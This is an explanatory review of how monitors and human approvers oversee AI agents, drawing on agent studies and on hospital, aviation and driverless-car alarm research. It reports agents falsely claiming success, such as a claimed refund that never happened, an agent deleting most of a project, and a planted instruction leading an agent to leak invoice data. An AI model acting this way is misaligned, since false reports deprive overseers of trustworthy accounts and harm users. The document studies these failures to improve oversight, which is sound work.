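Monitors are bad at noticing when an agent has left a required step undone. On 240 runs that experts had checked, the best existing model identified 49% of the unfulfilled obligations, and three models built specifically as guardrails identified at most 6%. Five general-purpose models did worse on obligations that arose early, finding 43% on average when at most four actions followed but 25% when more than 16 did. A monitor could therefore block the last step of the database move and then find nothing wrong with the result, since the agent had done nothing forbidden.

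The agent's own report may not reveal the problem either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 customer-service conversations, and in 36% of those failures the agent's last message claimed success. One agent told a customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database showed neither.

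Agents reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The rate varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In a second set of 1,879 failed runs by older models on personal apps, agents reported success in 76%.

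Asking another model to review the conversation helped little. When reviewers could flag a tenth of the conversations, the best language-model judge caught 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier trained on the wording of the conversations caught 72%. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as signs of success, but false successes contain them too.

None of these failures resulted from a block known to be wrong, so the figures don't show how often blocked agents hide a partial state. The second set also leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped mid-task and reported nothing, and these are the most similar to an interrupted database move.

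A misleading or missing report makes the task harder for whoever takes over. *Do Not Restart* (2026) warns that a second agent may overlook unfinished work or repeat steps that have already taken effect, for example by paying an invoice twice. Sankar and colleagues record each approved call before it runs so that, if the outcome is unknown, another agent can't repeat an action that should happen only once.

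### When a cautious stop is dangerous

Engineers outside AI have long worked with machines that are unsafe to stop abruptly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a chemical plant, where a sudden halt may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so operators follow a fixed shutdown sequence. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for the ability to reverse actions as well as stop them, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

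Safety tests rarely check whether stopping a task partway causes harm. In one family of scenarios, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) interrupts agents that control equipment such as medication dispensers, and an agent fails if it carries on afterward. An agent that stopped halfway through dispensing a dose would therefore pass.

No study described here counts how often a wrong block leaves a dangerous partial state, and direct measurements are missing for substitute actions too. The concern about partial states rests on the mechanism, experiments with faulty tools, and analogies with other automated systems.

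Waymo's driverless cars provide a well-documented analogy for agents stopped partway through a task. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution". On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

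Waymo (2026) later reported to California's regulator that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and that it suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve.

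According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

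The confirmation checks did not cause all of this. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and the city says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Firefighters met the first obstructing car at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably didn't cause that incident. The ambulance call at 5:14 p.m. and the second fire at 5:32 p.m. came during the surge, but neither filing establishes why those cars had stopped.

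The checks resemble a monitor that sends doubtful actions to a person, although here the car itself asked for approval. Waymo says they had worked well in smaller outages. They failed when one event made hundreds of cars uncertain at once, which a false alarm rate measured on ordinary days wouldn't have predicted. Waymo hasn't reported how many unsafe crossings the checks prevented, so it's unclear whether they did more harm than good overall. Waymo has kept the checks but can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

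## What people do when asked to approve too many agent actions

Waymo's remote staff fell behind when too many cars sent requests for help at once. A person who approves an agent's actions can avoid such a backlog by reading each request less carefully, so an overload may not cause a delay.

When a monitor sends every doubtful action to a person for approval, each false alarm takes up the person's time and attention, but it blocks the action only if the person rejects it. The monitor in the earlier invented example raises 999 false alarms per 100,000 actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that people took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary approval prompt and 39 seconds when it came with a full history of the task. Answering all 999 false alarms would take about 4.5 hours with ordinary prompts, or almost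 11 hours with full histories.

When a person reviews the actions a monitor flags, the pipeline stops a harmful action only if the monitor flags it and the person rejects it. If the monitor's recall is *r* and the person rejects a share *h* of the harmful actions it flags, the pipeline stops *r* × *h* of all harmful actions. A stricter monitor raises *r*, but the extra prompts may lower *h*. If recall rises from 90% to 99%, the pipeline stops more harm only if *h* falls by less than about a tenth of its value, such as from 50% to 46%. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention of people asked to approve many mostly harmless actions, could easily cancel this gain.

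### How closely people check

Anthropic says that in Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before it edits files, runs tests or executes most commands. The user can approve an action once or allow it from then on. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The company suspects that many users approve by reflex. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because if only one action in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans doesn't prove it either, because a user may reject a harmless plan to have the work done differently. To measure how many dangerous actions people approve, researchers have to deliberately insert some among the actions people review.

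Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's monitor, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

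The monitor and the testers both stopped 137 commands, the monitor alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110. If the testers had been asked only about the commands the monitor flagged, and had answered as they did in the study, only the 137 would have been stopped, or 13% of all the commands. If they had instead reviewed only the commands the monitor allowed, the share stopped would have risen only from the monitor's 89.0% to 89.6%. The 13% is probably too low for a real pipeline, since people who saw only flagged commands would get far fewer prompts and might take each one more seriously.

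Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue from the session can explain only a small part of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

The testers also had little to lose because the projects weren't their own, and developers might protect their own files more carefully. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands the monitor would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

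Code review provides independent evidence of declining attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. From the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest tenth, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, making close checking less necessary, and the study didn't measure code quality directly.

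People describe themselves as more careful. Among 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permission requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Some may be overestimating their care. The first study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing.

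### Turning the prompts off

Users can also stop the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which lets the agent act without asking, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62% includes anyone who has permanently allowed a single harmless command, as well as people who work in bypass mode every day.

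UpGuard (2026), an outside company that sells security products, examined more than 18,000 settings files for coding agents and found a similar pattern, with one in five developers letting the agent take high-risk actions without human oversight. The sample may be unusual because UpGuard collected the files from public code repositories, where developers don't usually put them.

A permanent permission is dangerous when it covers much more than the request that prompted it. As UpGuard explains, a useful rule has to cover commands that are similar but not identical, so the agent may propose allowing a command with any arguments. A developer tired of approving the same Python test may end up allowing every Python script, including one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word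 in one file. The approval prompt included an option to stop asking about that editing command for any file.

A tired reviewer still rejects a few dangerous commands, but a permanent permission reduces *h* to zero for everything it covers. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow all programs in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Claude Code suspends these rules in auto mode so that the monitor can check the commands, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

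Turning off a safeguard can cause harm long afterward. In one case from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection had blocked legitimate work, but turning it off also exposed every other file. The study lists automatic approval as a cause in 80 of the 290 public reports it analysed. Because it covers only reports of problems, it can't show how often people turn off prompts without harm.

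People also approve actions automatically for reasons other than fatigue. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users may be tired of prompts, but they may also have learned which tasks they can trust the agent with. Products also limit users' choices. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to frequent prompts is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

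### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, and graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

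These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. If it flagged auto-mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates.

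Users also chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each call by hand when working on production systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore have had more opportunities for serious harm, regardless of who was checking the calls. Session length could bias the comparison the other way, because an agent that works longer without interruption has more chances to do damage.

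Manual mode also doesn't guarantee that a person saw every command, because permanent permissions still apply. Some of the harm may have come from actions that nobody had to approve. The comparison tests manual mode as people use it, which helps developers choose a default setting, but it can't show how well people judge the prompts they do see.

All this evidence comes from the company that sells the monitor, and the sessions came only from accounts that agreed to share their data. The tester study is stronger evidence than the flagged sessions because the people and the monitor judged the same commands. The flagged sessions make it less likely that the result depends on an artificial test, but they don't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

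### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs. The average player missed about a third of the threats, a much smaller share than the 86% that Anthropic's testers approved.

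About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. In ordinary work, a developer may approve hundreds of commands without meeting a threat, and has little reason to expect one. The game therefore probably overstates how well people would watch a real agent, although the time limit may have caused some mistakes that a developer would avoid.

Like the test sets used for monitors, the game also makes suspicion look more accurate than it would be in practice. Suppose a player blocks two thirds of threats and a fifth of safe commands. If 34% of commands were threats, about 63% of the blocked commands would be threats. If only one command in a thousand were a threat, that share would fall to about 0.3%, and the player would block roughly 300 safe commands for each threat stopped.

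Players blocked many safe commands. They rejected a command to clear old build files, a routine step before rebuilding a program, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. People asked to approve commands can therefore block safe ones as well as miss threats.

Misses fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of a run. Wauters suggests players may have been hurrying to answer a few more before time ran out. Runs averaged only about ten decisions, so the game can't show how attention changes after hundreds.

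### False alarms or too many prompts?

Fatigue could come from false alarms, which teach people that prompts seldom matter, or from having too many decisions to make. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reduced both causes in a preregistered experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven belonged to the assigned task, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

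One group reviewed all 18 actions. A second group reviewed only ten, three of them harmless, because a model had already allowed eight other harmless actions. The second group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the first group, a difference that could be chance. If false alarms or the number of prompts had been making people careless, the second group should have done better.

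The session may have been too short to tire anyone, and some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let the assistant announce their trip publicly, so they were evidently paying some attention to the content of each prompt.

A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing from "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because each person's own rules determined which actions they saw. But people had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, which shows why "ask" is not a safe compromise between allowing and forbidding.

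A simpler cause of many mistakes is that the prompt doesn't contain what the person needs to know. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that anything is wrong.

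In one test, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 33% when the prompt included the user's original restriction and a full history, and 24% when it arranged the same facts to explain the combined effect of the agent's actions. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. Twelve decisions are too few to cause much fatigue, so missing information probably caused many of the errors with the ordinary prompt. Most real approval prompts contain little more than the raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

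More information helps only if people read it. In the browser game, players approved a command that ran a project script 65% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Full histories more than doubled the time per decision in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, so attaching one to every prompt could make fatigue worse.

The table compares the studies that included actions people should have rejected.

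| Study | Prompts per person | Share that people should have rejected | Share of those that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | One prompt per session | 86% |
| Wauters, browser game | About 10 | 34% | About 34% |
| Yan, every action | 18 | 39% | 40% |
| Yan, after screening by a model | 10 | 70% | 46% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 12 | 50% | 55% |
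| Hossain and colleagues, full information | 12 | 50% | 24–33% |

People did worst where dangerous prompts were rarest, as the false-alarm explanation predicts. But the testers, unlike the game's players, also didn't know to look for threats. In the other rows, a higher share of bad requests didn't reliably lead to better decisions, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

Simulations can't settle the question, because they rest on assumptions about how fatigue works. Turan's simulated reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes less reliable with every further action, harmless or not. When 64% of actions went to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when all actions did. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so the assumption that reviewers start out perfect is far too optimistic.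 *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also assumes a rate of fatigue, concludes that asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

An experiment could separate the two causes by giving every participant the same number of prompts and varying how many were harmful. Developers needn't wait for the result, because nearly all prompts in ordinary work are false alarms, and removing them addresses both causes. In the invented example, halving the monitor's false positive rate with recall unchanged would cut the prompts from 1,089 to about 590 and raise the harmful share from 8% to 15%. Asking for approval of a whole plan instead of each step would also mean fewer prompts, but the person would have to spot a dangerous step before knowing exactly which commands the agent will run.

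## What alarm studies in hospitals, aircraft and vehicles show

Hospitals and air traffic control centres used automatic warnings long before AI agents had monitors. Researchers in these fields have studied what happens when a block stops something necessary, and whether people become careless because alarms are false or because there are too many. Both questions are still unclear for agents.

### A block that delayed treatment

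The closest parallel to an overcautious monitor is a hospital computer that blocks a doctor's order. Patients who take the anti-clotting drug warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed, but a few need both. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania telephoned clinicians who ordered the two together, yet some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

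Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a stricter method that they and their colleagues began at two hospitals in August 2006. Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, most of them junior doctors. Half continued to receive the pharmacists' calls. For the rest, the computer refused an order for one drug if the patient was already taking the other. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get an exception by calling the pharmacy about an urgent case or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians gave the pneumonia reason for only seven alerts.

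The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group. In the other group, the alert would have appeared 148 times, and clinicians responded in the desired way in 13.5% of those cases. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though it still made a difference at the end.

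The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive preventive doses of it. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, the board had initially rejected the study because the alert seemed so obviously effective that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

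The ten-minute measure couldn't have revealed these delays. It counted an alert as a success if the drug wasn't reordered within ten minutes, even when the clinician had given up on an antibiotic that the patient needed. Developers who judge a monitor by the number of actions it blocks make the same mistake. The researchers found the delays only because they checked for them every month.

The alerts in the hard-stop group involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a necessary drug delayed or omitted. None of the 52 had a recorded injury as a result, but with so few patients, the true injury rate could be as high as about 6%. The trial also didn't measure how much bleeding the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Someone who favours blocking when in doubt could argue that the board saw the delays but couldn't see the prevented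 bleeding.

Brian Strom, who led the trial, considered this drug interaction one of the very few known to matter, and the computer easily detected it. The alert was wrong only for patients who needed both drugs despite the risk. A monitor for agents can make the same kind of error when it correctly identifies a risky action but has no information about what will happen if the action isn't taken.

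Reviews of other hospital alerts are more encouraging. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all of them found that alerts improved prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patients' health also found a benefit. The review mentions one worrying result besides the warfarin trial, a rise in infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. Harm from alerts therefore seems uncommon, although studies that measure only prescribing can't detect it.

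Another systematic review focused on hard stops. According to TechTarget, it concluded that hard stops have an important role but need to be introduced carefully, by assessing possible harms and continuously involving the people who use them. In one of the studies reviewed, clinicians accepted the hard stops, probably because the stops were rare.

### Barcodes that would not scan

Nurses in many hospitals scan a barcode on each medicine and another on the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The software warns them if the medicine, dose, time or patient doesn't match the order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied how nurses used these checks at five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and analysed a month of records from four of the hospitals.

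Nurses overrode the medication check for 10.3% of doses and the patient check 4.2% of the time. They had to give a reason, and most reasons concerned the equipment or labels.

| Check overridden | Recorded reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Barcode would not scan, cause not stated | 77% |
| Medicine | Barcode missing or unreadable | 16% |
| Patient | Wristband missing or unreadable | 60% |
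| Patient | Equipment failure, such as a dead battery | 22% |

Many of these cases resemble wrong blocks, because the nurse was probably giving the right medicine to the right patient and the system couldn't confirm it. But the nurses supplied the reasons themselves, and some may have reported a scanning problem when they were only in a hurry.

Other overrides happened because the software was too rigid. In one case, the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets, but the scanner would accept only a single 40 mg tablet. In another, a patient needed 4 mg of a drug that came in a 10 mg syringe, so the nurse had to override an overdose alarm to give the correct dose. A nurse who overrides false alarms every day has less reason to stop and think when an alarm is right.

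Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses scanned a spare copy of a patient's barcode instead of the wristband, so the system could confirm one patient's identity while another received the medicine. Others carried scanned medicines for several patients at once, or muted the alarms so patients could sleep. The nurses were usually trying to do legitimate work, but their workarounds also disabled the check when it would have caught a mistake.

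The study lists errors that each workaround could cause, such as giving medicine to the wrong patient, but doesn't count how many occurred. *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2008) describes reports of actual errors after staff worked around the checks or overrode alerts. It also cites studies in which barcode systems reduced medication errors by 65% to 86%, although Koppel and colleagues thought such reductions had not been clearly demonstrated. If those figures are even roughly right, hospitals were safer with an imperfect check than with none, and the best remedy was to fix the barcodes and equipment.

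The problem has persisted. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a recent review of studies in hospitals, reports that the technology can easily lose its benefits when it fits poorly with nurses' work. In *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, researchers observed nurses memorising which medicines to give instead of taking the electronic record to the bedside.

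### Why clinicians ignore alerts

Alert fatigue, the medical counterpart of approval fatigue, has at least two possible explanations. One is overload, where clinicians receive so much information, much of it useless, that they can't pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, where people stop responding to an alert as it becomes familiar. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

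Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. If that pattern continued, three more reminders per visit would reduce acceptance by about two thirds. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone didn't explain fatigue.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats.

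Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, which recommended flu vaccinations. That decline probably occurred because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders are too few to rule desensitisation out, and the paper cites an earlier study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

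These results suggest that both false alarms and the number of alerts contribute to fatigue. But they are only correlations, and repeated alerts stood in for uninformative ones because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand. The findings for drug warnings are weaker because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further.

Removing useless alerts may help. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital discontinued irrelevant drug alerts. But some of that fall may only reflect the change in which alerts were counted. If pharmacists nearly always overrode the discontinued alerts, removing them would lower the average even if nobody paid more attention to the rest.

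Researchers also disagree about what counts as alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined the term in a way others could measure. Only three reported how often clinicians overrode alerts inappropriately. A high override rate, like a high approval rate for agents' prompts, doesn't prove fatigue. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The fall in correct rejections during Anthropic's tester sessions comes closer to that standard.

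### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work when it is silent. In theory, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. These two rates can be very different. In the earlier invented example, only 8% of the monitor's flags are correct, but 99.99% of the actions it passes are harmless, so a sensible person would doubt the monitor when it flags an action and trust it otherwise.

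People may respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right, a habit known as probability matching. Ancker and colleagues suggest this may help explain why clinicians override so many alerts. A reviewer who stopped 8% of the invented monitor's flagged actions and couldn't tell correct flags from false ones would stop only about 7 of the 90 harmful actions it had flagged.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge and reporting when it went out of range. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. Some students worked alone, and others had an automated aid that announced when it detected a problem.

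The researchers compared a perfect aid with two that were each wrong in 32 trials. One imperfect aid caught every problem but raised many false alarms, and the other never raised a false alarm but missed most problems. The students knew which kind of error to expect. The last column shows how well they distinguished real problems from normal readings, on a standard scale where higher is better.

| Aid | Problems the aid caught | False alarms | Students' response time | Detection score |
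|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students using an aid that caught every problem but raised many false alarms did worse than students with no aid. The students with the aid still agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, so they weren't simply ignoring it. They were slower to respond, probably because they checked the gauge before trusting an alarm. The cry-wolf effect can therefore delay responses even when people eventually act on nearly every real alarm.

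False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence. Because this aid never missed a problem, students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet they steered the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose aid missed most problems watched the gauge more, but when an alarm sounded they responded as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

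The experiment supports the idea that a monitor with higher recall can lead to worse results once people are involved. But each group had only eight students, and researchers using other tasks have found that misses can reduce compliance too. It also measured people's performance without treating a missed problem as worse than a false alarm. If missed harms are severe enough, a monitor with many false alarms could still be the better choice.

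In the experiment, 56% of the aid's alarms were correct, which is also unusually high for a system prone to false alarms. Someone reviewing flags that are correct 8% of the time would have more reason to distrust them.

### Controllers who kept responding

Evidence from real air traffic control contradicts the laboratory result. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to study 497 of these alerts at five facilities and classified 47% as false. Yet at facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close.

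Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains why false alerts did so little damage. They can follow the aircraft on radar, so they don't depend on the alert to discover a problem. The students in the laboratory could check the gauge too, but reading it took effort and distracted them from the other task. Checking is often even harder for people who approve agents' actions, because the approval prompt may leave out the facts they need to judge the action.

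False alerts may also have been too rare at these facilities to cause distrust. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances. The estimate was based partly on whether controllers responded, so it may include real warnings that they ignored. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and judged 313 false. Controllers who cope well when half of alerts are false might not cope well when nearly all are.

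The comparison between facilities is also limited because there were only five. Still, it is evidence from professionals doing their normal work, and it shows that false alarms don't always make people careless. The effect depends largely on whether people can judge the situation without the alarm.

### Safeguards turned off because of false alarms

Even attentive controllers can't respond to a warning that someone has disabled. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 crashed while approaching Guam's airport. *Boeing 747-300*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that 228 of the 254 people on board died.

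After the crash at Guam, investigators found that the radar system's warning to controllers about dangerously low aircraft had been disabled in almost all of Guam's airspace. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) explains that this was a deliberate change to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. Settings prepared in March 1993 had restricted the warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which is about 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, so the change removed correct warnings along with the false ones.

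According to the investigation's findings, published by the FAA (2022), the system would have produced a warning about 64 seconds before the crash if it had worked as originally intended. For the warning to save the aircraft, a controller would have had to notice it and contact the crew, and the crew would have had to climb in time. The *Aircraft Accident Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the crew's mistakes as the probable cause. It lists the disabled warning as a contributing factor, along with the FAA's poor management of the system, the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training.

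A similar decision preceded a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself, with a human backup driver at the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that the car's emergency braking was off during automated driving "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but neither was active.

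Uber had also limited its own software's ability to brake. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It delayed any planned braking for one second and handed control back to the driver. When this delay began in Tempe, the software could still have braked to reduce the force of the impact.

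Video showed the driver looking down just before the crash. The driver started to steer less than a second before impact and braked only afterwards. According to the preliminary report, the system was not designed to alert the driver, but according to IEEE Spectrum, the feature alerted the driver while it delayed braking. In either case, the driver had too little time to brake in place of the automatic system.

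Uber's engineers had a real problem, because a car that brakes sharply for no reason can cause a crash. But their solution depended on a person being ready to take over immediately. Developers make a similar assumption when they respond to a monitor's false alarms by sending doubtful actions to a person instead of blocking them.

The two crashes show that false alarms can reduce safety even if every operator remains attentive, because the people who configure a system may respond by removing its protection. The crashes do not show how often disabling an alarm is dangerous, because investigators study the cases that end in disaster and not the many journeys on which a suppressed alarm would have been false.

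### What carries over to software agents

The findings about fatigue and distrust apply mainly to the people in an agent pipeline. An agent doesn't get tired and can't ignore an enforced block. But earlier blocks may remain in its context, the text it works from, so a series of wrong blocks could affect how it interprets a later, correct one. The hospital and aviation studies can't show whether this happens.

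The accidents are relevant because developers set up the monitors that check agents, and they can add an exemption as broad as the one at Guam to stop false alarms.

The findings on workarounds apply more directly to agents. Nurses worked around barcode checks for many practical reasons unrelated to fatigue, such as a dead battery or a damaged label. A blocked agent also has a task to finish, though we can't predict from the hospital rates what it will do. The hospital studies do show that a workaround can remove protection even when the person using it means no harm.

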